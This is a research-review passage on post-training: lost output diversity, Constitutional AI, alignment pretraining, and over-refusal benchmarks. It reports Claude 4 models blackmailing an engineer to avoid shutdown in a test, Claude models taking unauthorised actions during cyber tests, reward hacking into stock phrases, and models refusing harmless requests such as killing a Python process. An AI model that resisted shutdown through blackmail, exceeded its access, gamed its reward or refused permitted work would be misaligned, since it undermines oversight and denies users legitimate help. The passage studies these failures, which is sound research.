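If each model's answers become less varied, different models might also end up giving similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. It compared numerical representations of the answers' meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In the best-known example, which asked for metaphors about time, most answers compared time to a river.

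It is hard to decide what counts as high similarity. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of unrelated answers, which is between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference point. But any two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20% to 32% of these pairs also exceeded 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that time was one of the least varied of twelve topics, although "river" did appear in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models.

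Their criticism seems right. A smaller effect remains, but its importance is unknown. Neither study included human answers to the same requests, so it isn't clear how much more varied people would be. The similarity scores also lack a comparison to base models, so they can't show how much of the sameness is due to post-training.

### Where the variety goes

Researchers disagree about whether post-training destroys variety or exposes a narrowness that was already there. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides good evidence for the first view. It uses three versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. The Think version learned to reason at length from the outputs of two other models. The Instruct version learned to answer directly from a broader mix of sources. The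 RL-Zero version skipped fine-tuning and preference training and went straight to reinforcement learning, mostly on particular kinds of task such as mathematics or code. The table gives the change in diversity of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
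|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data matters more than the method, since the Think and Instruct models went through the same three stages but lost variety at different points. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model. They also claim that the lost variety can't be restored when the model is in use, but they tried only switching off its written reasoning.

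Some of the lost variety had no value, since a base model that gives nine different wrong answers to a sum is more varied than one that always gives the right answer. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity among correct answers only. By that measure, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following formatting instructions and 38% on simple Python programming.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) make the case for the second view. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics they later tested. The model still favoured one comparison for four of the five topics. They then added one odd example per topic, such as time as a sandwich, but the model kept comparing time to a river.

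Fortier and colleagues made answers less varied without training a model. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the request, the Llama base model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, and the OLMo 3 base model compared it to a thief in 85%. The answers were more varied without this opening. Yang and colleagues had likewise found that short assistant-style openings reduce the number of plausible next tokens in a base model.

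*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) offers a way to fit these findings together. It tested models on 15 random-choice tasks, such as rolling a die, each introduced in 100 wordings. The numbers a base model chose most often depended heavily on the wording. After fine-tuning, the wording hardly mattered, and the model almost always followed one pattern that the base model had already shown under some wording. Preference training then shifted more probability onto that pattern's most likely choices.

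So a base model contains many narrow habits, and its variety comes largely from switching between them. Post-training selects one of these habits, which explains why a cheerful opening can have a similar effect. The data may still affect how narrow the result is. Fortier and colleagues overstate their case when they say that fine-tuning cannot introduce a new favourite, because the odd metaphor for time did become one once they included it five to seven times. They also acknowledge that they fine-tuned only one base model and never examined its pretraining text.

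A third explanation, which Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite in *Narrative Flattening*, comes from Zhang and colleagues (2025), who argue that annotators systematically prefer familiar text. The formula above shows why even a weak preference of this kind would matter. Suppose annotators consider the four metaphors equally good but add a bonus of α times the logarithm of each answer's original probability. Training then raises every probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales. If α equals β, "river" rises from 40% to 53% and "glacier" falls from 10% to 3%.

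This explanation fits the poetry contest but is incomplete, because fine-tuning narrows models before anyone has rated their answers. Li and colleagues also found this narrowing in fiction. They had a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue stories from *The New Yorker* and measured how unevenly each continuation moved between themes. The base model's continuations were 8.0% less uneven than the human authors', and fine-tuning on examples increased the gap to 15.1%. Later preference training flattened the stories further.

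### Larger models lose more

Anthropic's early results suggested that the alignment tax on benchmark scores shrinks as models grow. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found the opposite trend for variety. They asked base and instruction-tuned models to write stories, using Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. The researchers argue that large models fit the post-training examples more closely, and those examples cover a narrow range. Consistent with this explanation, adding more examples reduced variety further.

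A developer who measured this loss on a small model would therefore underestimate it in a large one.

### How much of this is due to safety?

Safety training probably causes little of the loss of variety. Kirk and colleagues rewarded a model only for the quality of its summaries, not for harmlessness, and variety still fell substantially. A polite opening also reduces the variety of a base model's outputs, without any further training. These effects come from making a model into a good assistant, regardless of what it refuses to do.

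Safety training might add to them, since refusals tend to sound alike. Measuring how much it adds would require a paired comparison of the variety in two assistants' answers to harmless requests, and none of the experiments above included one. GPT-4's calibration figures don't isolate the effect of safety training either, because they cover all its post-training at once.

It would be unfair to attribute the whole loss of variety to safety. But Anthropic claimed "essentially no cost" for helpfulness and harmlessness training together, and benchmarks that didn't measure variety could not support a claim that broad.

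### Getting the variety back

The easiest remedies to apply are prompts. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers at once with a probability for each, then draws one from the list. Zhang and colleagues proposed this method and reported 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of ordinary prompting in creative writing. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably increased measured diversity. But prompting doesn't restore all the lost variety. When Springer and colleagues used a related prompt that asks for several different stories in one conversation, the instruction-tuned models remained less varied than their base models.

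Developers can also train for variety directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a method that gives one model several numbered roles ("You are role 3") and has each role answer the same prompt. A role earns a bonus if its answer is far in meaning from the nearest other answer and a reward model rates it highly enough. Without the second condition, the model could earn the bonus by writing nonsense. When the user gives no role, the model behaves as a normal assistant.

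When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave 18 different shades before MoDA training and 40 after it. On a set of creative and scientific tasks, MoDA scored 0.482 for diversity of meaning, compared with 0.274 for the best rival training method, and the model's average on seven general benchmarks rose by 10.3 points. MoDA training started from an assistant that had already lost variety, so these figures don't measure what share of the lost variety it restored.

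Springer and colleagues did compare their remedy with a base model. They label each pretraining document with its topic and other features, and train the model to choose such labels before it writes. Post-training then changes how the model writes but not which labels it chooses. For stories, this closed about 85% of the gap with the base model at 2.5 billion parameters. However, the method requires a change to pretraining, so it can't be applied to a model that is already trained.

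### Why the loss did not slow adoption

Post-training improved the Olmo models' individual stories but made them less varied. A judge model preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, while the effective number of different stories in a batch of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Most users see one answer at a time, so they get the better story and would notice the lost variety only if they asked repeatedly or compared answers with other users.

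For many paid uses, narrowness is an advantage, because customers are paying for reliability and a model becomes more reliable by repeating its best answer. On school mathematics problems, the Olmo base model was right 56% of the time on a single attempt, and the Think version was right 93% of the time. With 16 attempts at each problem, every version found a right answer to at least 94% of them.

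The loss of calibration was easy to overlook for a similar reason. Chatbot users read the words and never see the token probabilities. The tests that developers used to choose between models were also misleading. West and Potts found that models with higher scores on a popular leaderboard tended to do worse on their tests of unpredictability. A company that picked its releases by benchmark scores and user preference would have kept choosing the model with less varied output.

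## Training a model on written principles

Anthropic's first RLHF assistants often dodged sensitive questions. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. They replaced human judgements about harm with those of a language model applying a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution.

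### How Constitutional AI works

Anthropic started with an assistant it had trained only to be helpful, so the assistant complied with most harmful requests. The researchers gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, of which people had written 42,496 and a model had generated the rest. After the assistant answered, they told it to criticise its answer in light of a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and then to rewrite the answer. It went through this cycle of criticism and rewriting four times per prompt.

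In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends a fictitious app called VeryEasyHack. The assistant is then asked what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and it writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When asked to remove the harmful content, it rewrites the reply to advise strongly against hacking and warn of legal trouble. The training data pairs the user's question with the rewritten reply and omits the critique, so the next model learns to give the better answer straight away.

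Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers. Reward models trained on human judgements scored each successive rewrite as more harmless but less helpful. To keep the model helpful, the researchers also trained it on the original assistant's answers to 135,296 ordinary requests.

The second stage resembles RLHF, except that a model judges which answers are harmful. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a provoking prompt. A separate model reads them as options A and B, together with a principle, such as one that favours what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The researchers turned its probabilities for the two options into a label:

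preference for A = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)]

If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the label is 0.75. The researchers combined these labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness to train a single reward model. The rest of the training followed the usual RLHF procedure.

### The claim and its evidence

Anthropic claimed that, at a given level of helpfulness, the constitutional models were less harmful than models trained with human feedback, that they were "virtually never evasive", and that they needed no human labels for harm. However, people still supplied all the comparisons of helpfulness and many of the prompts. The method mainly saves labour when a developer changes the rules, because a new principle doesn't require a new round of human labels.

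Crowdworkers tested the first two parts by chatting with two models at once and picking the better reply at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The researchers tested several model sizes but concentrated on 52 billion parameters. At that size, they reported that the models that went through both stages were significantly more harmless than the RLHF models and not much less helpful. The first stage alone produced a model that was less helpful than either RLHF model and more harmful than the one trained for harmlessness. In a variant of the second stage, the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing. This made the final assistant slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful, so some of the conflict between the two goals remained.

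The comparison was somewhat unfair to RLHF. The researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The people who labelled the RLHF training data received no such instruction, and their choices probably taught the model to evade. As that model trained for longer, its harmlessness rating fell, although a separate score that estimates how far people succeed in provoking harmful text kept improving. The results are therefore good evidence that Constitutional AI fixed the evasiveness, but they don't establish that a model's judgements of harm are better than human judgements collected under the new instructions. The helpfulness ratings also came from open-ended conversation, in which crowdworkers would hardly notice a loss of a few points in mathematics.

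Bai and colleagues also reported that if reinforcement learning went on too long, the model learned unwanted ways to score highly on the reward model. Some replies to harmful prompts became too harsh, and many ended with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". For example, one model correctly rejected the idea that white people are superior to other races, and then told the user that they were worthy exactly as they were.

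The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, used all 16 instead of one, and made the labels less extreme. When the judging model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%. They judged some of these changes by reading samples, so it is hard to say how much of the problem remained.

### Does it work on smaller models?

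There was reason to expect the method to suit large models, because the judging model has to pick the less harmful answer, and larger models did this better on 438 test comparisons. However, the written critiques made a noticeable difference only in smaller models.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, tried the method on Llama 3 8B, a model less than a sixth the size of Anthropic's. Harmful prompts succeeded 71% of the time before the training and 42% after it. Helpfulness fell from 6.05 to 5.46 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions and their follow-ups from 1 to 10. Scores fell by 0.22 points for the first answers and by a full point for the follow-ups. The model also began to end its answers with the same pleasantries over and over, wishing the user a great day each time. Zhang traced this to rewritten answers full of repeated emojis, and concluded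 that a model needs a certain size before it can improve itself.

An earlier experiment makes that conclusion doubtful, although the two training recipes differed in several ways. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) applied the method to Mistral 7B, which is slightly smaller than Llama 3 8B, and found no significant loss of helpfulness.

| | Anthropic | Hugging Face | Zhang |
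|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (billions of parameters) | 52 | 7 | 8 |
| Helpful examples mixed with the rewritten answers | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Source of preferences about harm | A language model's choices | Rewritten answer preferred to the original | GPT-4o's choices |
| Final training method | Reinforcement learning | Direct preference optimization | Direct preference optimization |
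| Effect on helpfulness | "Without a great cost" | No significant loss found | 0.59 points lower on MT-Bench |

The missing helpful examples are a likely cause of Zhang's loss. Anthropic had added such examples to prevent this kind of loss, and Hugging Face warned that developers need enough of them to keep the rewritten answers from making the model worse. Hugging Face's own score after fine-tuning rose from about 6.25 to 6.38 when it added some constitutional data, but it thought the gain probably came from the skill of the assistant that wrote the data. In March 2024, a user reported on GitHub that the constitutional models did not reach the published MT-Bench scores.

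MT-Bench has only 80 questions, too few to detect small differences between models reliably. Assuming the difference between two models' scores varies by about 2 points from question to question, the formula for the smallest detectable gap gives 2.8 × 2 / √80, or about 0.6 points. Hugging Face's gain is far below that, and Zhang's average loss is about equal to it. Only Zhang's loss on follow-up questions clearly exceeds it. Hugging Face's safety test was even smaller, with ten prompts. Its constitutional model avoided harmful output on all ten, compared with five for the ordinary model. When the prompts included a well-known jailbreak, the constitutional model avoided harmful output on five.

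Two other studies suggest that size matters less than the model family and the data. Menke and Tan's *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* tested self-criticism in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It greatly reduced harm in the Llama-based models, but others struggled to recognise harmful text. Zhang's follow-up, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, used GPT-4o-mini to remove emojis and repeated sentences from the training data, after which the 8-billion-parameter model trained smoothly. This suggests that data quality matters, though the evidence is training curves, not new scores for helpfulness or safety.

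Model size probably matters indirectly, because a weaker model writes worse training examples for itself. A developer can compensate by cleaning the data and adding helpful examples. Neither Zhang nor Hugging Face applied the same training method to several sizes of one model, which would be necessary to measure the effect of size properly.

### Teaching Claude its constitution

Anthropic now has a much longer constitution for its assistant, Claude, and has also used written constitutions to train separate classifiers. *Alignment Pretraining* lists Constitutional AI among the methods common at leading laboratories.

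The training did not prepare Claude well for work as an agent. In one fictional test, a model about to be shut down finds compromising information about the engineer responsible and can use it for blackmail. The Claude 4 models of 2025 sometimes blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mostly to gaps in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools.

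Researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas like those in the test, with answers in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also reasoned about ethics reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

A quite different dataset worked equally well with only 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the largest set of test-like dilemmas. In it, users describe their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gives them thoughtful advice. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. To make the data, Claude reread each answer beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. This was the most important step, and it would have been familiar in 2022. Without it, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

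Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving admirably. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither described the test situations. In a separate experiment on a smaller Claude model, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in this set of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the blackmail test, misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations, even though its blackmail rate was also near zero and the two models would have seemed about equally safe on that test alone.

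These results do not establish whether the training reduced other capabilities, because the experiments measured only conduct and knowledge of the constitution. They did not test mathematics, programming or general knowledge.

### Adding good conduct to the pretraining text

*Alignment Pretraining* does give a figure for capability. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with about 1% of the training text made up of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. On test questions with one good and one bad option, the base model's share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%. The documents covered the same scenarios as those questions, but the share also fell from 40% to 6% on questions the documents did not cover.

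The effect persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the assistant trained on the added documents made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for an assistant that had the same post-training but no added documents.

The table gives the assistants' scores as percentages. For the last column, the researchers added the documents only during roughly the final tenth of the base model's training.

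| Test | No added documents | Added throughout | Added late |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53 | 51 | 47 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 83 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35 | 30 | 37 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 66 | 55 | 58 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33 | 31 | 32 |
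| Average | 49 | 45 | 47 |

The researchers call this tax minimal, which is generous given that scores on two tests fell by 11 points when they added the documents throughout training. They also describe MMLU scores as largely unchanged, but adding the documents late in training lowered them by 6 points. Some of the differences may be due to chance, because the researchers could afford only one training run for each version. They also suggest that any new text might lower the scores, since the developers of the original web data had selected it to do well on several of these tests.

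### Little cost or little effect?

OpenAI tried the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compares three versions of this model: one trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, one trained on as many about badly behaved AI, and one trained on neither. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to teach all three to reason, without any safety training. They did not differ significantly on competitive programming problems or on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. This suggests that the added documents did little harm to the model's capabilities, but GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a loss of several points there could have gone unnoticed.

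The documents also achieved little. Those about well-behaved AI still improved answers to the original two-option questions, though by less than before. In more realistic chat tests, models trained on documents about good AI and bad AI mostly behaved alike, and on one benchmark the model trained on the bad-AI documents did better. The good-AI documents did help with blackmail, however. When the models worked as agents, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI cautions that it tried only one kind of document at one stage of training, and may have used too few.

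A capability score doesn't distinguish these two situations, but Canale's definition of the alignment tax does, because it holds the level of safety fixed. The 6.9-billion-parameter models reached the goal of better answers to two-option questions, with an average loss of 2 to 4 points. OpenAI's version never reached the goal of better conduct by agents, so its tax for that goal is unknown, not zero. Constitutional AI in its 2022 form did better, since it clearly made conversations less harmful.

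Anthropic's own researchers have given different accounts of how far such gains extend. Kutasov and colleagues were encouraged that training on advice to users and stories about AI improved a model's conduct in quite different situations. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training data generalizes much better than other data, and mostly measured this with other artificial tests. They warned that these tests could not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

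In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and in some cases a configuration error had given the models internet access. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes the actions to two alignment failures: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

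## Refusal training and harmless requests

Anthropic wrote its first constitution partly because its assistants dodged sensitive questions. Other developers similarly found that models taught to refuse harmful requests also refused some harmless ones. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its second family of open models, reported that extra safety training did not noticeably reduce helpfulness. Yet when outside researchers asked the largest of these models how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*, it replied that it could not give advice on killing people, even in a game. Both findings were correct, and they differ because Meta and the outside researchers used different prompts.

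### How a model learns to refuse

Annotators first wrote prompts that might provoke a bad answer, along with a safe answer to each, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the pairs. After a few thousand pairs, annotators instead compared several of the model's answers to such a prompt and picked the safest. Meta used this preference data to train a reward model for safety, separate from the one for helpfulness, and then used RLHF to improve the model's scores.

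Meta's last step was context distillation, which Anthropic had used earlier to build its prompt of sample conversations into a model. Meta used it to build in instructions such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant". This caused more refusals on harmless prompts. When asked "Why do people think I like fried chicken?", the model lectured the user about racial assumptions. Meta therefore applied the method only to harmful prompts and kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the old one.

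Preference data doesn't state what annotators objected to, but developers can be more explicit. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which divide a safety policy into clauses and give the model feedback on each. For example, if one clause is that a refusal should not lecture the user, a short, polite refusal can receive a higher reward than one that lectures.

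Another approach is to limit how much safety the training demands. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers rank answers for helpfulness and harm separately. They trained a reward model on the first set of rankings and a "cost" model on the second, then adjusted the assistant to raise this quantity:

average reward − λ × average cost

The weight λ on harmlessness rises while the answers are more harmful than a chosen limit and falls once they are within it. The researchers found that training with a fixed weight tended to overdo one goal or the other.

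After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the test set. Its helpfulness rating from human judges also rose by 364 Elo points, which corresponds to beating the original model in about 89% of comparisons. But as in Anthropic's early tests, the gains from helpfulness training could have hidden a loss of helpfulness from the safety training. Dai and colleagues did not separately report how often the model refused harmless requests.

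### Flat scores, rising refusals

Meta's test of Llama 2 was better designed. It trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus different amounts of safety data, from none to all of its roughly 100,000 examples. Safety scores rose sharply with more safety data, while the average helpfulness score stayed flat. Meta thought helpfulness held steady because it already had so much helpfulness data.

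A model's average helpfulness score can stay flat even when a few of its answers become useless. In one test prompt, the user asks the model to play a woman who considers pineapple on pizza an abomination, and invites her out for a slice. The version trained without safety data accepted, and the helpfulness reward model scored its answer 0.84. The version trained with all the safety data declined, partly because calling the topping an "abomination" might be disrespectful to people who enjoy it, and its answer scored 0.04.

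Meta had noticed the model's caution while chatting with it, so it also counted false refusals, where the model refuses a harmless request. As Meta added safety data, false refusals on its ordinary helpfulness prompts rose from one to eight, still only 0.05% of those prompts. On 210 borderline prompts, chosen because they looked harmful but weren't, the rate rose from 15% to 27%. When one of these prompts asked for a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, the model warned the user about crack cocaine and offered advice on addiction.

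The two rates differ by a factor of more than 500, and what a given person experiences depends on how often they ask borderline questions:

refusal rate = share of ordinary requests × 0.05% + share of borderline requests × 27%

The model will refuse about 0.3% of a user's harmless requests if 1% of those requests are borderline. For a security researcher whose harmless requests are borderline half the time, it will refuse 13.5%. An average over all users would not show this difference.

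### Why "kill" can trigger a refusal

Programmers "kill" a process when they stop a running program. A model that understands this usage has no reason to refuse to explain how, but refusal training doesn't necessarily reward understanding. Suppose that 1,000 of the training prompts contain the word "kill" and 980 of them are about violence. A model that refuses all 1,000 will be right 98% of the time, so training does little to teach it the difference. After training, the same rule makes it refuse harmless questions about how to kill a process, how to kill weeds or how to kill time at an airport.

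Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, call this lexical overfitting, meaning that the model is too sensitive to particular words. They could not confirm it directly because developers don't publish their safety data, but the pattern of errors fits. Llama 2 often identified a question as being about a game or a figure of speech but still objected to the violent word. The largest Llama 2 model also refused far more harmless prompts than a Mistral model a tenth of its size, so general ability did not prevent the problem.

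If this explanation is right, over-refusal is partly a fault in the data. A developer could reduce it by adding harmless prompts that contain alarming words, so that those words alone no longer predict the right response.

### XSTest: 250 questions that only sound dangerous

XSTest contains 250 handwritten harmless questions, 25 of each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in games, definitions, historical events and private details of fictional characters. It also has 200 harmful questions that differ as little as possible from the harmless ones, such as asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process (a running Python program). Without the harmful questions, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

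Röttger and colleagues tested three models and read every answer themselves. They tested two of the models with and without a safety-focused system prompt, which is instructions that the developer places before each conversation.

| Model | Harmless: fully refused | Harmless: partly refused | Harmful: fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B), original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2 (70B), no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 0% |
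| Mistral (7B), safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Mistral (7B), no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 0.5% |

Llama 2 refused harmless requests largely because of its system prompt, which Meta dropped after Röttger and colleagues, among others, criticized it. Removing the prompt cut full refusals of these requests by more than half without any retraining, and the model still didn't fully answer any of the harmful questions. The original prompt had therefore made the model less helpful with almost no measurable gain in safety on this test.

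GPT-4 did well on both halves. It fully refused 16 harmless questions, 13 of which asked for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. On the other nine types of harmless question, it refused 3 out of 225. Röttger and colleagues point out that OpenAI may have wanted the model to be very careful about privacy, and that few people ask such questions. They also warn that a low refusal rate on XSTest proves little, since the test covers only short English questions of a few kinds.

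### OR-Bench: a much harder set

XSTest soon became too easy, and by 2024 Llama 3 could answer nearly all of its harmless questions. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) therefore automated the writing of harmless test prompts in *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral, a lightly restricted model, write harmful requests in ten categories and turn each one into five harmless requests that a model might still refuse. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a "hard" set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. Another 600 prompts are harmful ones that models should refuse.

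The researchers tested 32 models from eight families. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also refused more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). The researchers concluded that most models trade helpfulness on harmless prompts for safety. The table shows how often successive models refused the prompts in the hard set.

| Family | Early model | Later model | Latest model tested |
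|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.1: 99.8% | 3 Opus: 91.0% | 3.5 Sonnet: 43.8% |
| GPT | 3.5 Turbo (March 2023): 57.4% | 3.5 Turbo (January 2024): 12.7% | 4o (August 2024): 13.0% |
| Llama (70B) | 2: 96.0% | 3: 37.7% | 3.1: 3.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 1.0: 9.7% | | 1.5: 88.0% |

Some of the progress on harmless prompts reduced safety. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 62% of the harmful prompts, fewer than its predecessors. But the GPT-4 models were much safer than that version and refused about as few harmless prompts, so the correlation of 0.89 describes what developers had typically achieved by 2024, not the limit of what was possible.

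The tradeoff between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones also varied between models. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt telling models to be both helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones. Mistral Large refused about 20% more of the harmful prompts and only 10% more of the harmless ones.

The absolute refusal rates on the hard set mean little, because the researchers chose prompts that models had refused. This selection also exaggerates some of the improvement in newer models. The researchers chose the prompts using refusals from some of the older models, but probably not from Claude 3.5 or Llama 3.1, which came out after the first version of OR-Bench.

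Some of the refusals may be correct, because some of the prompts may be harmful. In a check against experts, the three judging models wrongly accepted 16% of harmful prompts as harmless. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the candidates were harmful, which they consider an overestimate, 1.8% of the finished set would be. That would be about 1,400 of the 80,000 prompts, more than the hard set contains, and models are especially likely to refuse such prompts.

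The Llama 2 results show how much the choice of test prompts matters. The first two rows are Meta's own measurements of a model trained on all its safety data, and the last two are for the 70-billion-parameter model without a system prompt.

| Harmless prompts | How the testers chose them | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's helpfulness set | Ordinary requests | 0.05% |
| Meta's borderline set | Requests with alarming words | 27% |
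| XSTest | Handwritten questions that resemble harmful ones | 14% (fully) |
| OR-Bench hard set | Requests that several models had refused | 96% |

Any of these figures could appear in an honest report. The first is the most informative about a typical user, and the last is useful only for comparing models.

### Claude and Gemini in public use

Users soon noticed such failures. Anthropic released Claude 2.1 in November 2023, and Cui and colleagues cite a thread from that year on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, about the model's refusal to kill a Python process. OR-Bench results support the complaint. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the benchmark's full set of 80,000 harmless prompts, compared with 49% for an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that was also prone to over-refusal.

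When Anthropic announced Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier models had often refused unnecessarily and said that the new ones were much less likely to. Cui and colleagues present their results as a challenge to this claim, since Claude 3 still refused more than most rivals. They had also rejected Claude 3 Opus as a judge of which prompts were safe because it was too conservative. But their results are compatible with Anthropic's claim, which compared Claude 3 with Claude 2.1. All three Claude 3 models refused fewer prompts in the hard set than Claude 2.1 had. The larger improvement came with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose technical report also indicates that Claude 3 had refused too much.

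In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones. Google admitted that the model had also become far more cautious than intended and had refused some innocuous prompts. The OR-Bench results suggest that this caution did not go away quickly. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a text model from the same year, refused 88.0% of the hard set, compared with 9.7% for Gemini 1.0 Pro, though it was also significantly safer. The refusals Google admitted to may have had a different cause, since they involved pictures and OR-Bench tests text. Still, Gemini shows that over-refusal does not automatically decline from one generation to the next.

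These companies all treated over-refusal as a defect to fix. None gave up refusal training, which they could hardly do without, whatever it cost.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

A model trained to refuse unsafe requests has to classify each request as safe or unsafe, and surface cues can mislead it in either direction. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI asked the reasoning model o3 for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It gave full calculations when they phrased the request as an engineering problem, but refused a request for the same information that included the words "tell me how to light".

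OpenAI's alternative, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, is called safe-completion training. Fine-tuning first teaches the model three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer to a safety-related request:

reward = helpfulness × safety

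Both scores run from 0 to 1. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. Detailed instructions for a weapon might score 1 and 0, for a reward of 0. General advice that leaves out the dangerous part might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The reward therefore favors helping as far as the policy allows. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of the risks or a safer way to reach the same goal.

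Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and keeping everything else the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The prompts came from real ChatGPT conversations on sensitive topics. Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

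| Human reviewers' judgement | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than the other | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

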